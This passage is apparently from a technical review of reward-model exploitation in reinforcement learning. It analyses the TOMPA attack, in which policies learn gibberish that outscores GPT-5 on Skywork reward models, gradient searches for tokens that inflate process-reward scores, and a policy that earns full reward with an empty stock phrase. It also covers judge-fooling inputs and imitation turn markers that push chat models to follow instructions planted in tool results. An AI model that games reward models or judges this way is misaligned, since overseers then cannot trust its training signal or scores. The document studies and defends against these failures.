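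Both versions report the same average rewards to two decimal places, for the random sequences as well as for the attack. If Zhang and colleagues had run the experiment once with raw IDs and again with decoded text, the two sets of rewards should differ at least slightly. This is clearest for the random sequences, because when a tokenizer re-encodes 2,048 randomly chosen fragments, some neighbours will almost certainly merge into longer tokens. The reward model would then receive a different input and give a different score. The rewards most likely come from one set of runs that the two versions describe differently, but the matching averages don't show which description is accurate.

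One number did change. The April version gives a success rate of 98.0% on both reward models, while the current version gives 97.6% on the Llama one. The current version defines the attack success rate as the share of individual responses that score above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, so 97.6% means that 781 of the 800 responses succeeded. A share of the 100 prompts would be a whole-number percentage. The April figure could be either 784 of 800 responses or 98 of 100 prompts. If it counted prompts, such as those where the eight responses on average beat the GPT-5 answer, both rates could come from the same scores. This would fit the unchanged averages, but it is a guess based on arithmetic.

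Neither the method nor the set-up in the current version explains the change in the interface, so the discrepancy is unresolved. Someone with the reward model could test part of it by entering one of the printed gibberish responses as ordinary text. A score close to the printed one would show that the response works as text, however it first reached the reward model. A much lower score would support the April account, provided that the printed response was complete and its special tokens were copied intact.

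### Thousands of tokens that become one

The rule for Qwen IDs beyond the end of Llama's shorter vocabulary, which become Llama's last valid ID, is known as clamping. It makes the mapping

$$\Phi(v) = \min(v,\ V_R - 1),$$

where $v$ is the policy's ID and $V_R$ is the number of entries in the reward model's vocabulary. The numbering starts at zero, hence the minus one.

The Hugging Face user sequelbox (2024) published the settings of Enigma, a coding model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*. Enigma's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so the last ID is 128,255, which the tokenizer file assigns to reserved special token 247. The same token fills the printed gibberish for the Llama reward model. The file is Enigma's, not Skywork's, but Skywork probably kept the same numbering, because developers rarely renumber a vocabulary when they fine-tune a model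 and the token matches the printed output.

The match is significant because the file lists a long series of reserved tokens before this one. Reserved tokens have presumably had little or no use in training, so the reward model's scores for any of them could be erratic. Each of the others corresponds to a single Qwen ID, but number 247 also receives every ID beyond the end of the table. If the policy had reached reserved tokens through the ordinary one-to-one mapping, there would be no particular reason for it to settle on the last.

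The number of Qwen IDs that collapse onto this token is Qwen's vocabulary size minus 128,256. Assuming a Qwen3 vocabulary of roughly 150,000 entries, that is about 22,000 IDs, or 15% of the vocabulary. The share of tokens affected in responses will be different, since some entries occur far more often than others.

Clamping makes the reserved token much easier to discover. If, for illustration, the untrained policy gave each of those 22,000 IDs a probability of one in a million at every position, any single ID would appear about once in every 500 full-length responses, but all of them together would appear about 45 times in each response. The policy would therefore produce responses with different numbers of copies of the reserved token from the first step, and GRPO could start comparing them.

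It also makes the token easier to reinforce. All 22,000 IDs become the same token before the reward model processes them, so it can't distinguish between them, and an update that raises the probability of any one of them reinforces that token. Nobody can recover the original Qwen tokens from the printed gibberish either, because a long run of reserved token 247 could be one Qwen token repeated or hundreds of different ones.

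Many copies of the reserved token are evidently not enough for a high score. In the April version, the random sequences came from the policy's vocabulary. If the program clamped them the same way, about 300 of the 2,048 positions in each sequence would have held token 247, yet the average score was −3.42. (The current version describes the sequences only as uniformly sampled IDs. If those came from Llama's vocabulary, most sequences wouldn't contain the token.) The winning responses must have had far more copies, a better arrangement of them, or the right fragments between them.

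The reward model's input again depends on which account of the interface is right. If the program passed the mapped IDs in directly, the model received ID 128,255 over and over. If the program decoded them first, each copy became a string of visible characters, and whether that string turned back into one ID depends on how the tokenizer handles the names of special tokens.

The attack also works without the clamp. When the policy is the Llama model and the reward model is the Qwen one, every ID the policy can sample has an entry in the longer vocabulary. The mapping is then one-to-one, and the policy can't reach roughly the last 15% of Qwen's entries. Even so, the attack averaged +16.86 on the Qwen reward model, about twice the reference score. Zhang and colleagues got an even higher average on the Llama reward model, +43.78, by shuffling a single shared vocabulary, which leaves no IDs out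 of range. So clamping probably explains which gibberish scored well on the Llama reward model in this experiment, but not why gibberish could score well at all.

For a team worried about an accidental mismatch, the Qwen reward model is the more relevant case. Without a clamp, a program that passes Qwen IDs to a Llama reward model would probably crash in its first batch. A batch of 512 full-length responses contains about a million tokens, so even if only one token in 10,000 were out of range, the batch would contain around a hundred invalid IDs. If the program instead passed Llama IDs to a Qwen reward model, training could run to the end without an error message.

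## The same attack with one shared tokenizer and a shuffled vocabulary

In the attacks described so far, the gibberish came from a difference between two vocabularies. This difference may have caused the high scores, or it may only have helped training reach strings that the reward model would overrate anyway. The current version of the TOMPA paper includes an experiment, absent from the April version, that partly separates these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with a policy and a reward model that share a tokenizer.

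### One shuffle for the whole run

With a shared tokenizer, the identity mapping has no effect because each ID stands for the same text in both models. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a random permutation of the ordinary token IDs, which they generated once before training and applied to every response. Special tokens keep their IDs. The rest of each training step is the same as in the identity attack.

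The policy's eight-entry vocabulary can serve both models in an example.

| Policy's token | ID | ID after the shuffle | Text the reward model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (end of turn) | 0 | 0 | (end of turn) |
| "Par" | 1 | 6 | "cat" |
| "is" | 2 | 4 | "." |
| "Paris" | 3 | 7 | (a space) |
| "." | 4 | 5 | "Rome" |
| "Rome" | 5 | 1 | "Par" |
| "cat" | 6 | 3 | "Paris" |
| (a space) | 7 | 2 | "is" |

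If the policy writes "Paris.", the reward model receives a space followed by "Rome". If it writes "cat.", the reward model receives "ParisRome". With a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries instead of eight, a fluent answer becomes a string of unrelated fragments.

The shuffle leaves special tokens fixed, so a response still ends where the policy ended it, and no common word can become a special token. This also removes the shortcut created by clamping, which turned thousands of Qwen IDs into the same reserved Llama token. If Llama's reserved tokens are also fixed, the policy can send one to the reward model only by sampling it, which an ordinary language model almost never does.

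### Results on the two reward models

Zhang and colleagues kept the data and the main training settings from the identity attack. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against the Llama reward model. Before training, its shuffled responses had an average reward of −18.15, and 1.125% of them beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. After training, the average was +43.78 and every response beat GPT-5's.

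The starting success rate corresponds to nine of 800 responses, which suggests that the −18.15 average comes from the evaluation prompts. If so, it is directly comparable to the −3.42 for uniformly random token IDs, and a difference in prompts can't explain why shuffled language scores so much worse. According to the April version, none of the random sequences beat GPT-5 on this reward model, so GPT-5's answers can't have had extremely low scores. The untrained policy's nine successful responses must therefore have scored far above its average, which gave GRPO something to reinforce.

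Against the Qwen reward model, with Qwen3-8B as the policy, the trained attack averaged +14.81, and 743 of its 800 responses outscored GPT-5's. Success depended mostly on the prompt, since 48 of the 57 failures came from six of the 100 prompts, on which all eight responses failed. This is probably because the attack's scores hardly varied (the lowest of the eight responses to a prompt averaged +14.04 and the highest +15.49), while GPT-5's varied more. GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12, but one of the printed examples scored +18.50, well above a typical response from this attack.

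One printed response answers a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. It repeats the German word "jetzt", the Chinese word for "tasty" and code identifiers such as "LoginPage". It scored +15.56, while GPT-5's story scored +14.38. The response also contains the markers that open and close a reasoning block. Qwen3 normally writes these markers before an answer, so they probably passed through the shuffle unchanged.

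| Reward model | Policy | Mapping | Mean reward | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen3-8B | Identity, with clamping | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Identity | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B | Random permutation | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The permutation did better than the identity mapping on the Llama reward model and worse on the Qwen one. The policy changed along with the mapping, so these results don't show that either mapping is stronger. The Llama policy got the higher average on both reward models, so a difference between the policies could explain the whole pattern. Comparing the mappings would require holding the policy fixed, for example by running the Qwen policy against the Llama reward model with the out-of-range IDs handled the same way and a shuffle added.

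### What a shuffle can't change

The experiment shows that a policy can learn to produce high-scoring gibberish even when it and the reward model use the same tokenizer, as long as something scrambles the text between them.

A shuffle also has a mathematical property that the clamped mapping lacks, which is that it rules nothing out. Let $\sigma$ be the permutation and $\pi_0(o \mid x)$ the probability that the untrained policy samples the sequence $o$ after prompt $x$. The shuffled sequence is $z = \sigma(o)$, and each $z$ comes from exactly one $o$. The probability of producing it is therefore

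$$P(z \mid x) = \pi_0\big(\sigma^{-1}(z) \mid x\big),$$

and the highest reward that any sequence can reach is the same with and without the shuffle:

$$\max_o\, \mathcal{R}\big(x, D(\sigma(o))\big) = \max_z\, \mathcal{R}\big(x, D(z)\big),$$

where $D$ is decoding with the shared tokenizer. The shuffle changes only how likely the policy is to try each string. In the toy vocabulary, the right answer is still available. The policy would have to write "catis" for the reward model to receive "Paris.". In principle, then, the policy could have learned to write good answers in cipher. It would have had to relearn the language under a new numbering from nothing but scores, and gibberish evidently paid off sooner.

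Suppose a winning response reaches the reward model as text $y$ after the shuffle and scores +44. A policy without the shuffle would also get +44 by writing $y$ directly, so the flaw is in the reward model, and repairing the interface wouldn't remove it.

This last step assumes that the program submits the gibberish as text, as the current version describes. The permutation results appear only in that version, so no other description conflicts with them. But the description of the identity attack changed between versions without explanation, which is a reason for some caution here too.

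If any policy can produce the winning strings, the shuffle presumably helps in the same way as the identity mapping: it starts the search in gibberish, where adding or removing one fragment can raise the score. As a rough calculation, if a fluent policy gives each suitable fragment a probability of one in a million, a sequence of ten particular fragments has a probability of $10^{-60}$ at any given position. A 1,500-step training run would contain only about 1.6 billion positions, even if every response reached the maximum length. This exaggerates the difficulty, since many different strings may score well and GRPO can build one up gradually. But gradual progress requires a reward for each small step, and adding one stray fragment to a good answer is more likely to lower the score.

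### Searching for such strings directly

If high-scoring strings don't depend on a mapping, it should be possible to find them without one. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Under Attack* on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. They took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and searched for a fixed block of 1, 50 or 100 tokens that would raise the score of every solution it was added to.

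Their search uses the reward model's gradients, so unlike TOMPA it requires the model's weights. Each slot in the block starts as a blend of the whole vocabulary, with probability $p_{i,v}$ for token $v$ in slot $i$. The optimiser then maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in\mathcal{B}} R(q, \tau \oplus e) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v},$$

where $\tau \oplus e$ is the solution $\tau$ to question $q$ with the block $e$ of $k$ tokens added, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch of solutions. The right-hand term penalises blends. Its weight $\lambda$ grows over 1,000 iterations, which pushes each slot towards a single real token. Tiwari and colleagues ran the search on eight solutions from the 2024 competition and then tested the block on eight from 2025.

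| Reward model | Solutions | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Used in search | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| | New | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | Used in search | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| | New | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Used in search | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
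| | New | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. Adding a hundred tokens raised that estimate from about 25% to 95% for solutions that were still wrong, and by nearly as much on problems not used in the search for those tokens. The tokens were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". So added strings that contribute no reasoning can get very high scores from a reward model even without a second vocabulary.

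The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool. Its score never rose above 0.39, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size offers some protection, but their evidence is limited to one pair of models, eight solutions and a single random seed. The search with 100 tokens also did slightly worse than the search with 50, although it had far more strings to choose from. It may have missed the best string, so its failure doesn't show that the larger model can't be fooled.

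The Qwen scores are harder to interpret. Without any added tokens, the model scored the two sets of eight solutions 0.658 and 0.287, so the choice of solutions strongly affects the result. The model's score for a solution is the lowest score of any step, and the added tokens went between the question and the solution instead of at the end. Tiwari and colleagues credit the model's resistance to using the lowest score. Inserting tokens between the question and the solution might also have lowered the scores by itself.

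### Every token in the vocabulary

A search can cover every possible response if responses are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten reward models to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

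This test would show whether reward models overrate isolated fragments, because the vocabularies include pieces of code, odd whitespace and control tokens. On the two models whose rankings appear in the paper's main text, sensible words scored highest. A small Gemma-based model put "LOVE" and "felicity" near the top. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and ".assertFalse", a software-testing command, last. The gibberish that beat GPT-5 on TOMPA's Qwen reward model contained a similar command, "assertNotNull". These are different reward models, but the contrast suggests that the high scores in TOMPA come from how tokens combine over a long response, not from any one token.

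Searching every possible answer is practical only for single tokens, because two tokens from the Llama vocabulary already give about 16 billion combinations. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps single tokens, guided by the gradient, and was originally developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. They ran it on the small Gemma-based reward model, starting from a string of repeated x's. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", it produced an ungrammatical but on-topic answer that mentions "authentic Love" and ends with "Cheers friend!". This answer scored +9.68, while the best single token had scored +4.56 on the original question. When they searched for the lowest score instead, they got strings of code fragments that scored about −17.

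So on this reward model, with strings of about 20 tokens, a search that started from nonsense and had no mapping ended in something close to an answer. Starting from gibberish therefore isn't always enough to end in gibberish. This doesn't contradict TOMPA, because its responses had up to 2,048 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that they scored poorly when cut short. Christian and colleagues present the longer searches as a proof of concept and didn't test their other findings on them.

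### Training with no mapping

Neither of these searches trains a policy, so they can't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would reach gibberish on its own. The obvious control is to repeat TOMPA's training with the same policy, reward model and settings, including a KL weight of zero, but no mapping. With a shared tokenizer, this only requires skipping the replacement of IDs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run. If the policy still ended in gibberish scoring above +40, the shuffle would be unnecessary even as an aid to the search. If it settled on readable text with inflated scores, that would suggest the policy needs the shuffle to find the gibberish.

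The nearest available evidence is another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, who used GRPO to train a small Qwen policy on the 2024 problems with the process reward models' scores and no mapping. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions rather than gibberish.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641, but the rephrased solutions got 0.472. The wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

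The policy trained against the Qwen model reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 steps by giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reply contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes. This reward model had resisted the search for added tokens, but that didn't make it safe to train against.

The Skywork result is the more useful one for judging TOMPA. The token search had shown that a string of connectives could raise this model's score to 0.95, yet GRPO found a readable exploit instead. This fits the view that a fluent policy tends to find weaknesses close to fluent text, and that moving the search elsewhere takes something like a mapping. The comparison is loose because these reward models score steps in mathematical solutions, the policy was much smaller, and readable exploits already earned nearly the maximum, which left little to gain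 from gibberish. On the Skywork Llama reward model that TOMPA attacked, gibberish scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers, so the incentive to produce it might be stronger.

### Other shuffles and other reward models

Zhang and colleagues generated their permutation from a single random seed, 12345. A different seed would map the most common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, to different tokens, and so change most of the gibberish that an untrained policy first produces. Some shuffles may start closer to a high-scoring pattern than others. Running several seeds would show whether +43.78 is typical, and repeating runs with the same seed would show how much of the variation comes from training itself. They also don't report cutting the permuted responses short, so it is unclear whether the late jump in reward they found with the identity mapping occurs here too.

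They also don't report whether the gibberish that wins on one reward model scores well on another. This seems easy to test, because the winning responses are ordinary text and there are only 800 per experiment. High scores would suggest that many reward models share a weakness, while low scores would mean that training had adapted to one model's quirks and that a team could catch the gibberish with a second reward model.

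The evidence on readable text gives no reason to assume that the attack would transfer between reward models. When Christian and colleagues had ten reward models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, meaning they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. Part of the disagreement comes from the language model each reward model is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma do, while Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

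Those differences involve ordinary words. Two reward models could score "success" differently and still both give high scores to 2,000 tokens of gibberish. Both of TOMPA's target models also come from Skywork. If gibberish found on one scored well on the other, similar training data might be the cause, so a convincing transfer test would need a reward model from another developer.

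## Special tokens and characters that change between decoding and encoding

A program can decode with the policy's tokenizer and encode with the reward model's, as it should, and still give the reward model something other than what the policy wrote. Between the policy's token IDs and the reward model's input, the program may drop special tokens, clean up spaces, convert bytes to characters, normalise Unicode, add the chat template, encode the result and truncate it to a maximum length.

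GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so a change that affects all their scores equally does no harm. The harmful changes depend on what the policy wrote.

### Turning token IDs into text

Decoders usually drop special tokens such as the end-of-turn marker, so the text passed to the reward model no longer shows whether the policy had finished. For example, some tokenizers, including Qwen2.5's, give every digit its own token, so a length limit can stop a response at "The answer is 12" when the policy was about to write a 0. The reward model's template then adds its own end marker, which makes the unfinished answer identical to a finished answer of 12.

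The trainer still has the policy's token IDs, so it can check whether a response has an end token. TRL's PPO trainer has an option that subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any response without one. Hugging Face recommends this option for more coherent responses. A trainer that passes text to the reward model could use the same penalty to restore the lost information.

Some control tokens remain after decoding because a decoder typically drops only the tokens that the tokenizer's files declare special. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found that 56.2% of 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers register at least one control token as an ordinary token, most commonly the markers around tool calls and reasoning. These markers would presumably stay in the decoded text, and a reward model from another family would receive them as strings with no role in its own format.

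Some decoders also delete the space before a punctuation mark. This suits English prose, but it can break code. The command `git add .` stages the files in the current folder, while `git add.` is an error. If one response contains the correct command and another is the same except for the missing space, the reward model receives one string twice. Writing $T$ for the whole conversion from token IDs to the reward model's input,

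$$T(o_1) = T(o_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 = R_2 \;\Rightarrow\; A_1 = A_2 .$$

GRPO can't favour the correct command, however good the reward model is.

Incomplete characters cause a similar loss. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores each character as one to four bytes. The euro sign takes three and most emoji take four, but a single token may contain only some of a character's bytes. If generation stops after two bytes of a euro sign, the decoder substitutes a replacement character, often displayed as a question mark in a black diamond. The reward model's tokenizer then encodes that symbol, which the policy never generated. An incomplete emoji produces the same symbol, so nobody can recover the original bytes from the text.

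In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) checked what happens when a trainer decodes and re-encodes responses with the policy's own tokenizer. Among 24,576 responses sampled from four models, they found three that the length limit had cut inside a character. Only comparing the bytes revealed these cases, because the decoded texts had the same replacement character before and after re-encoding. The prompts were addition problems and English school mathematics, so the rate is probably higher in Chinese or Hindi, where almost every character takes several bytes.

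### Normalisation and the chat template

Unicode often has several ways to write text that looks the same. For example, "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Some tokenizers convert such variants to a single form before encoding. The mildest conversions lose nothing a reader would notice. Stronger ones, known as compatibility normalisation, also replace characters with simpler equivalents, so a superscript 2 becomes an ordinary 2. If the reward model's tokenizer does this, a policy that correctly writes 10² for a hundred would get the score for 102.

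Normalisation can also produce the spelling of a special token from a string that didn't contain it. Unicode has wide versions of the Latin letters and punctuation marks, for use alongside Chinese and Japanese text, and compatibility normalisation turns them into the ordinary ones.

A chat template adds markers and may also rewrite parts of the conversation. Dong and Qin constructed six cases in which a program reapplies a chat template after a conversation gains a turn, and the earlier text stayed the same in only two. They also had a program rewrite nine tool calls with sorted fields or tighter spacing, and the text changed in all nine. They chose these cases to show what can happen, so the counts aren't estimates of how often it does.

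A rewritten tool call usually has the same effect as the original, but rewriting can hide mistakes from the reward model. If a policy fills in the same field twice, many programs keep only the last value when they parse the call, so the reward model never receives the duplicate.

### Ordinary characters that spell a special token

Encoding can turn ordinary text in a response into a special token. For example, a chat format might name its end-of-turn token "/end/", and a user might ask how to close a turn in that format. The policy answers "Write /end/ last." in six ordinary tokens, then ends its turn with the real end-of-turn token. The decoder drops that final token, and the reward model's template adds a new one after the text. The reward model's input then depends on whether the encoder converts the "/end/" inside the response to ordinary tokens or to the end-of-turn token.

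| Position in the response | Encoder recognises markers everywhere | Encoder treats the response as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write " | "Write " |
| 2 | end-of-turn marker | "/" |
| 3 | " last" | "end" |
| 4 | "." | "/" |
| 5 | end-of-turn marker | " last" |
| 6 | | "." |
| 7 | | end-of-turn marker |

In the right-hand column, the reward model receives everything the policy wrote. In the middle column, the turn seems to end after "Write", and the words after it are outside any turn. A text-only log would be the same in both cases.

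The false marker can also change which position a program treats as the final one, where the reward model usually computes its score. Programs that score several responses together pad the shorter ones with extra tokens, so they need a rule for finding that position. If the program takes the last end marker, the score comes from position 5 in the middle column and still depends on the whole response, though with a false boundary inside it. If it takes the first, the score comes from position 2 and depends only on the prompt and "Write ", because the model processes text from left to right. The trainer still applies that score to all the policy's tokens, including the ones that had no effect on it. A program that uses the same token for padding and for the end of a turn could make this mistake while searching for where the padding starts. This is an inference from how such software can work,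 not a documented failure.

The first half of the problem does occur in practice. Of the 6,144 responses that Dong and Qin sampled from Llama 3.1 8B, three spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned it into the real one. That would be about one case every four training steps in a run that scores 512 responses per step, though three cases are too few for a reliable rate. In two of their three test settings, the model received its prompts without a chat template, which may have made it more likely to write template markers as text.

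All 256 tokenizers that Yang and colleagues tested recognised markers everywhere by default. The usual remedy is the `split_special_tokens` option, which encodes special tokens as plain text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still produced at least one control token from message text when it was on. The option covers only tokens marked as special in the tokenizer's files, so it misses many of the tool and reasoning markers. With the option on, 50 of the 59 Qwen tokenizers still produced control tokens from message text, while none of the eight from Meta did. These are chat tokenizers, but a reward model built on a chat model normally inherits its tokenizer.

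Even where the option works, encoding the response and the template together with it on turns the template's real markers into plain text as well. Yang and colleagues propose avoiding this by inserting the template's markers directly as token IDs. Everything else goes through an encoder that has no entries for control strings, so no message can produce a control token. On prompts without an attack, the result was identical to standard tokenization.

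A cruder fix is to delete marker strings from the response, but then the reward model would score "Write last." as an answer to the user's question. Yang and colleagues tested deletion by asking chat models to copy, count or edit text that contained the models' own control strings. Accuracy averaged 8.5% with standard tokenization, 2.2% when a filter deleted the strings, and 59.9% with Yang and colleagues' method.

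### Does the difference matter to a model?

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, isolated the effect of token IDs. They measured how often chat models followed instructions placed inside tool results and surrounded by imitation template markers. They then encoded the same markers as ordinary tokens, keeping the text and the total number of tokens fixed. For one kind of instruction, the rate fell from 97.8% to 39.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 83.4% to 75.3% for Qwen3-8B, apparently because Qwen3-8B could still infer from the text that a new turn was meant to begin.

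They attribute the effect to training, which places these markers only at real boundaries, so the model learns to treat the marker's internal vector as the start or end of a turn. When they swapped in the vector of a different control token, the effect stayed at or near full strength on the two models they tested this way.

Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference in a related test. With a simple system message, chat models followed an instruction placed after an imitation turn boundary 99.9% of the time when the boundary markers were encoded as control tokens and 92.8% of the time when they were encoded as plain text. Without the markers, the rate was 62.4%. So text that looks like a turn boundary can influence a model even when it is encoded as plain text.

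Both studies tested chat models that act on instructions, and neither measured a reward model's score. Reward models also train on conversations in which markers appear at real boundaries, so a false marker probably affects their scores too. The direction and size of that effect are unclear.

### Truncation

The last operation truncates the encoded input to the reward model's maximum length. Cutting the end removes the conclusion of a long answer and probably the template's end marker, so the reward model computes its score partway through a sentence. Cutting the beginning keeps the response but may remove the prompt it answers.

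Either way, the trainer applies the score to the full response. If the policy writes a good opening and then rambles past the limit, training would reinforce the rambling along with the opening.

Truncating a response can change its score greatly, as it did when Zhang and colleagues cut the end off TOMPA's gibberish. Ordinary answers may be much less sensitive, but a team can't assume that a truncated response will score close to the complete one.

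### Tokens that a model has rarely processed

Even text that arrives intact can include tokens that the reward model handles badly. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced such "glitch tokens" to the usual practice of training the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different data. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own ID, but if the string is rare in the model's data, the model hardly learns what that ID means.

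The best-known under-trained token is " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed the token as under-trained in both, but not in GPT-2. Some under-trained tokens are left over from byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a vocabulary, which forms long tokens by joining shorter ones and keeps the pieces. For example, "TheNitrome" stayed in GPT-2's vocabulary after "TheNitromeFan" got its own entry, though the shorter token is rarely used to encode text.

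A model represents each input token as a vector. Training adjusts that vector only when the token occurs, apart from weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. For a token that never occurs, the vector after $n$ steps is

$$e_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n\, e_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta$ = 0.0003 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, about 5% of the starting vector is left after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its random starting value. In both cases, the rest of the network has had no training on how to handle the vector, so its output is hard to predict.

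Land and Bartolo used this to find suspicious tokens from the weights alone. They then asked the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance of appearing. This confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. Most were odd fragments, but some everyday characters also failed the test. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return (part of a Windows line break) appeared untrained.

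The problem persists in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models and found that an average of 14.88% failed. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and one wrong answer counted as a failure. The rate is far above Land and Bartolo's typical range of 0.1% to 1%, but the tests differ, and a model that can use a word correctly may still fail this one by miscounting its letters.

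The way developers build the vocabulary also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers of similar size trained on the same text. The one that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding parts of words.

Converting text between tokenizers can introduce barely trained tokens that the policy never used. A policy might write an unusual identifier as several ordinary tokens, while the reward model's tokenizer encodes the whole string as a single, barely trained token. Tang and colleagues show a model that describes an icon library when given "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when given "fortawesome", which its tokenizer encodes as a glitch token. Adding or removing a space may therefore also determine whether the reward model receives a token it can interpret.

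Tang and colleagues fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, without changing the model, by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same text. This suggests that the models can usually handle the string itself.

None of these studies measured under-trained tokens in reward models. A reward model starts from a language model and then usually trains on a much smaller set of preference data, so tokens that were already rare get little further training. The reward model may score these tokens too high or too low, and reinforcement learning would favour those it scores too high. The reserved token that fills much of TOMPA's high-scoring gibberish on the Llama reward model may be one of them.

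### Malformed responses and automatic judges

In the current version of the TOMPA paper, Zhang and colleagues summarise three studies that give some idea of how damaged or nearly empty text can affect an automatic grader's score, though none of the studies tested a tokenizer mismatch.

Two of the studies concern judges, which are language models prompted to grade responses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) showed that even trivial models got high scores when they submitted structured gibberish that disrupted the judge's evaluation template. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that a word such as "Solution", or just a colon, could earn a high score regardless of the answer's quality.

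*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) found that inserting empty characters or malformed tokens exposed weaknesses in verifiers that use language models to check whether an answer is correct.

The inputs resemble what a faulty handover might produce, such as a replacement character or a response truncated to little more than "Solution:". But the researchers wrote them deliberately. A judge also follows written grading instructions, which a response can interfere with, while a reward model that returns only a number usually has none. Zheng and colleagues' result may therefore carry over least to such a reward model. The closest equivalent there is a response whose text becomes a false turn marker, as in the "/end/" example.

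## Same text, different tokens: re-encoding with a single tokenizer

Decoding a response to text and re-encoding it can produce different tokens even when every character is preserved, as with the two ways of spelling "Paris." in the toy vocabulary. This can happen even when the policy's own tokenizer does both steps.

### Why encoding doesn't undo decoding

The Qwen2.5 vocabulary has entries for "The", "T" and "he", an example from Dong and Qin. The tokenizer starts from small pieces and joins neighbours in a fixed order of priority, so it always encodes the word as the single token "The". The policy doesn't follow that procedure and may generate "T" and then "he".

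Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy assigns probability 0.6 to "The" and 0.01 to "T" at the start of a response, and 0.3 to "he" after "T". It then writes the word as two tokens with probability 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or about once in every 200 times it writes the word.

Re-encoding can merge tokens or move the boundary between them. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym training software, describes a policy that writes "Ski" and "nny". Re-encoding that text may produce the single token "Skinny", or the two tokens "Skin" and "ny". A program that only compared the number of tokens would miss the second change, because there are still two.

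### One reward, two updates

A reward computed from the text is the same for "The" and for "T" plus "he", and so is the advantage. The reward therefore can't favour either sequence. But the trainer has to raise or lower the probability of specific tokens, and for a positive advantage it raises one of these two quantities:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{T} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{he} \mid x, \text{T}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log \pi_\theta(\text{The} \mid x).$$

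Reinforcing "T" followed by "he" makes "T" more likely as an opening token, while reinforcing the single token "The" makes "T" less likely, because the probability added to "The" comes from the other tokens, including "T". If the policy sampled "T" and "he" but the trainer re-encoded the text as "The", the update would push the probability of "T" in the wrong direction.

The error also affects later tokens that re-encoding didn't change. The policy sampled everything after "The" with "T" and "he" in its context, while the trainer computes those tokens' probabilities with "The" in the context. NVIDIA warns that training algorithms tolerate small mismatches of this kind, but large ones typically crash a run.

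### Carrying the sampled tokens

The team behind Agent Lightning, Microsoft's software for training agents, named the problem retokenization drift in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The team also counts reformatted tool calls and differing chat templates as drift, but those usually change the text as well as the tokens.

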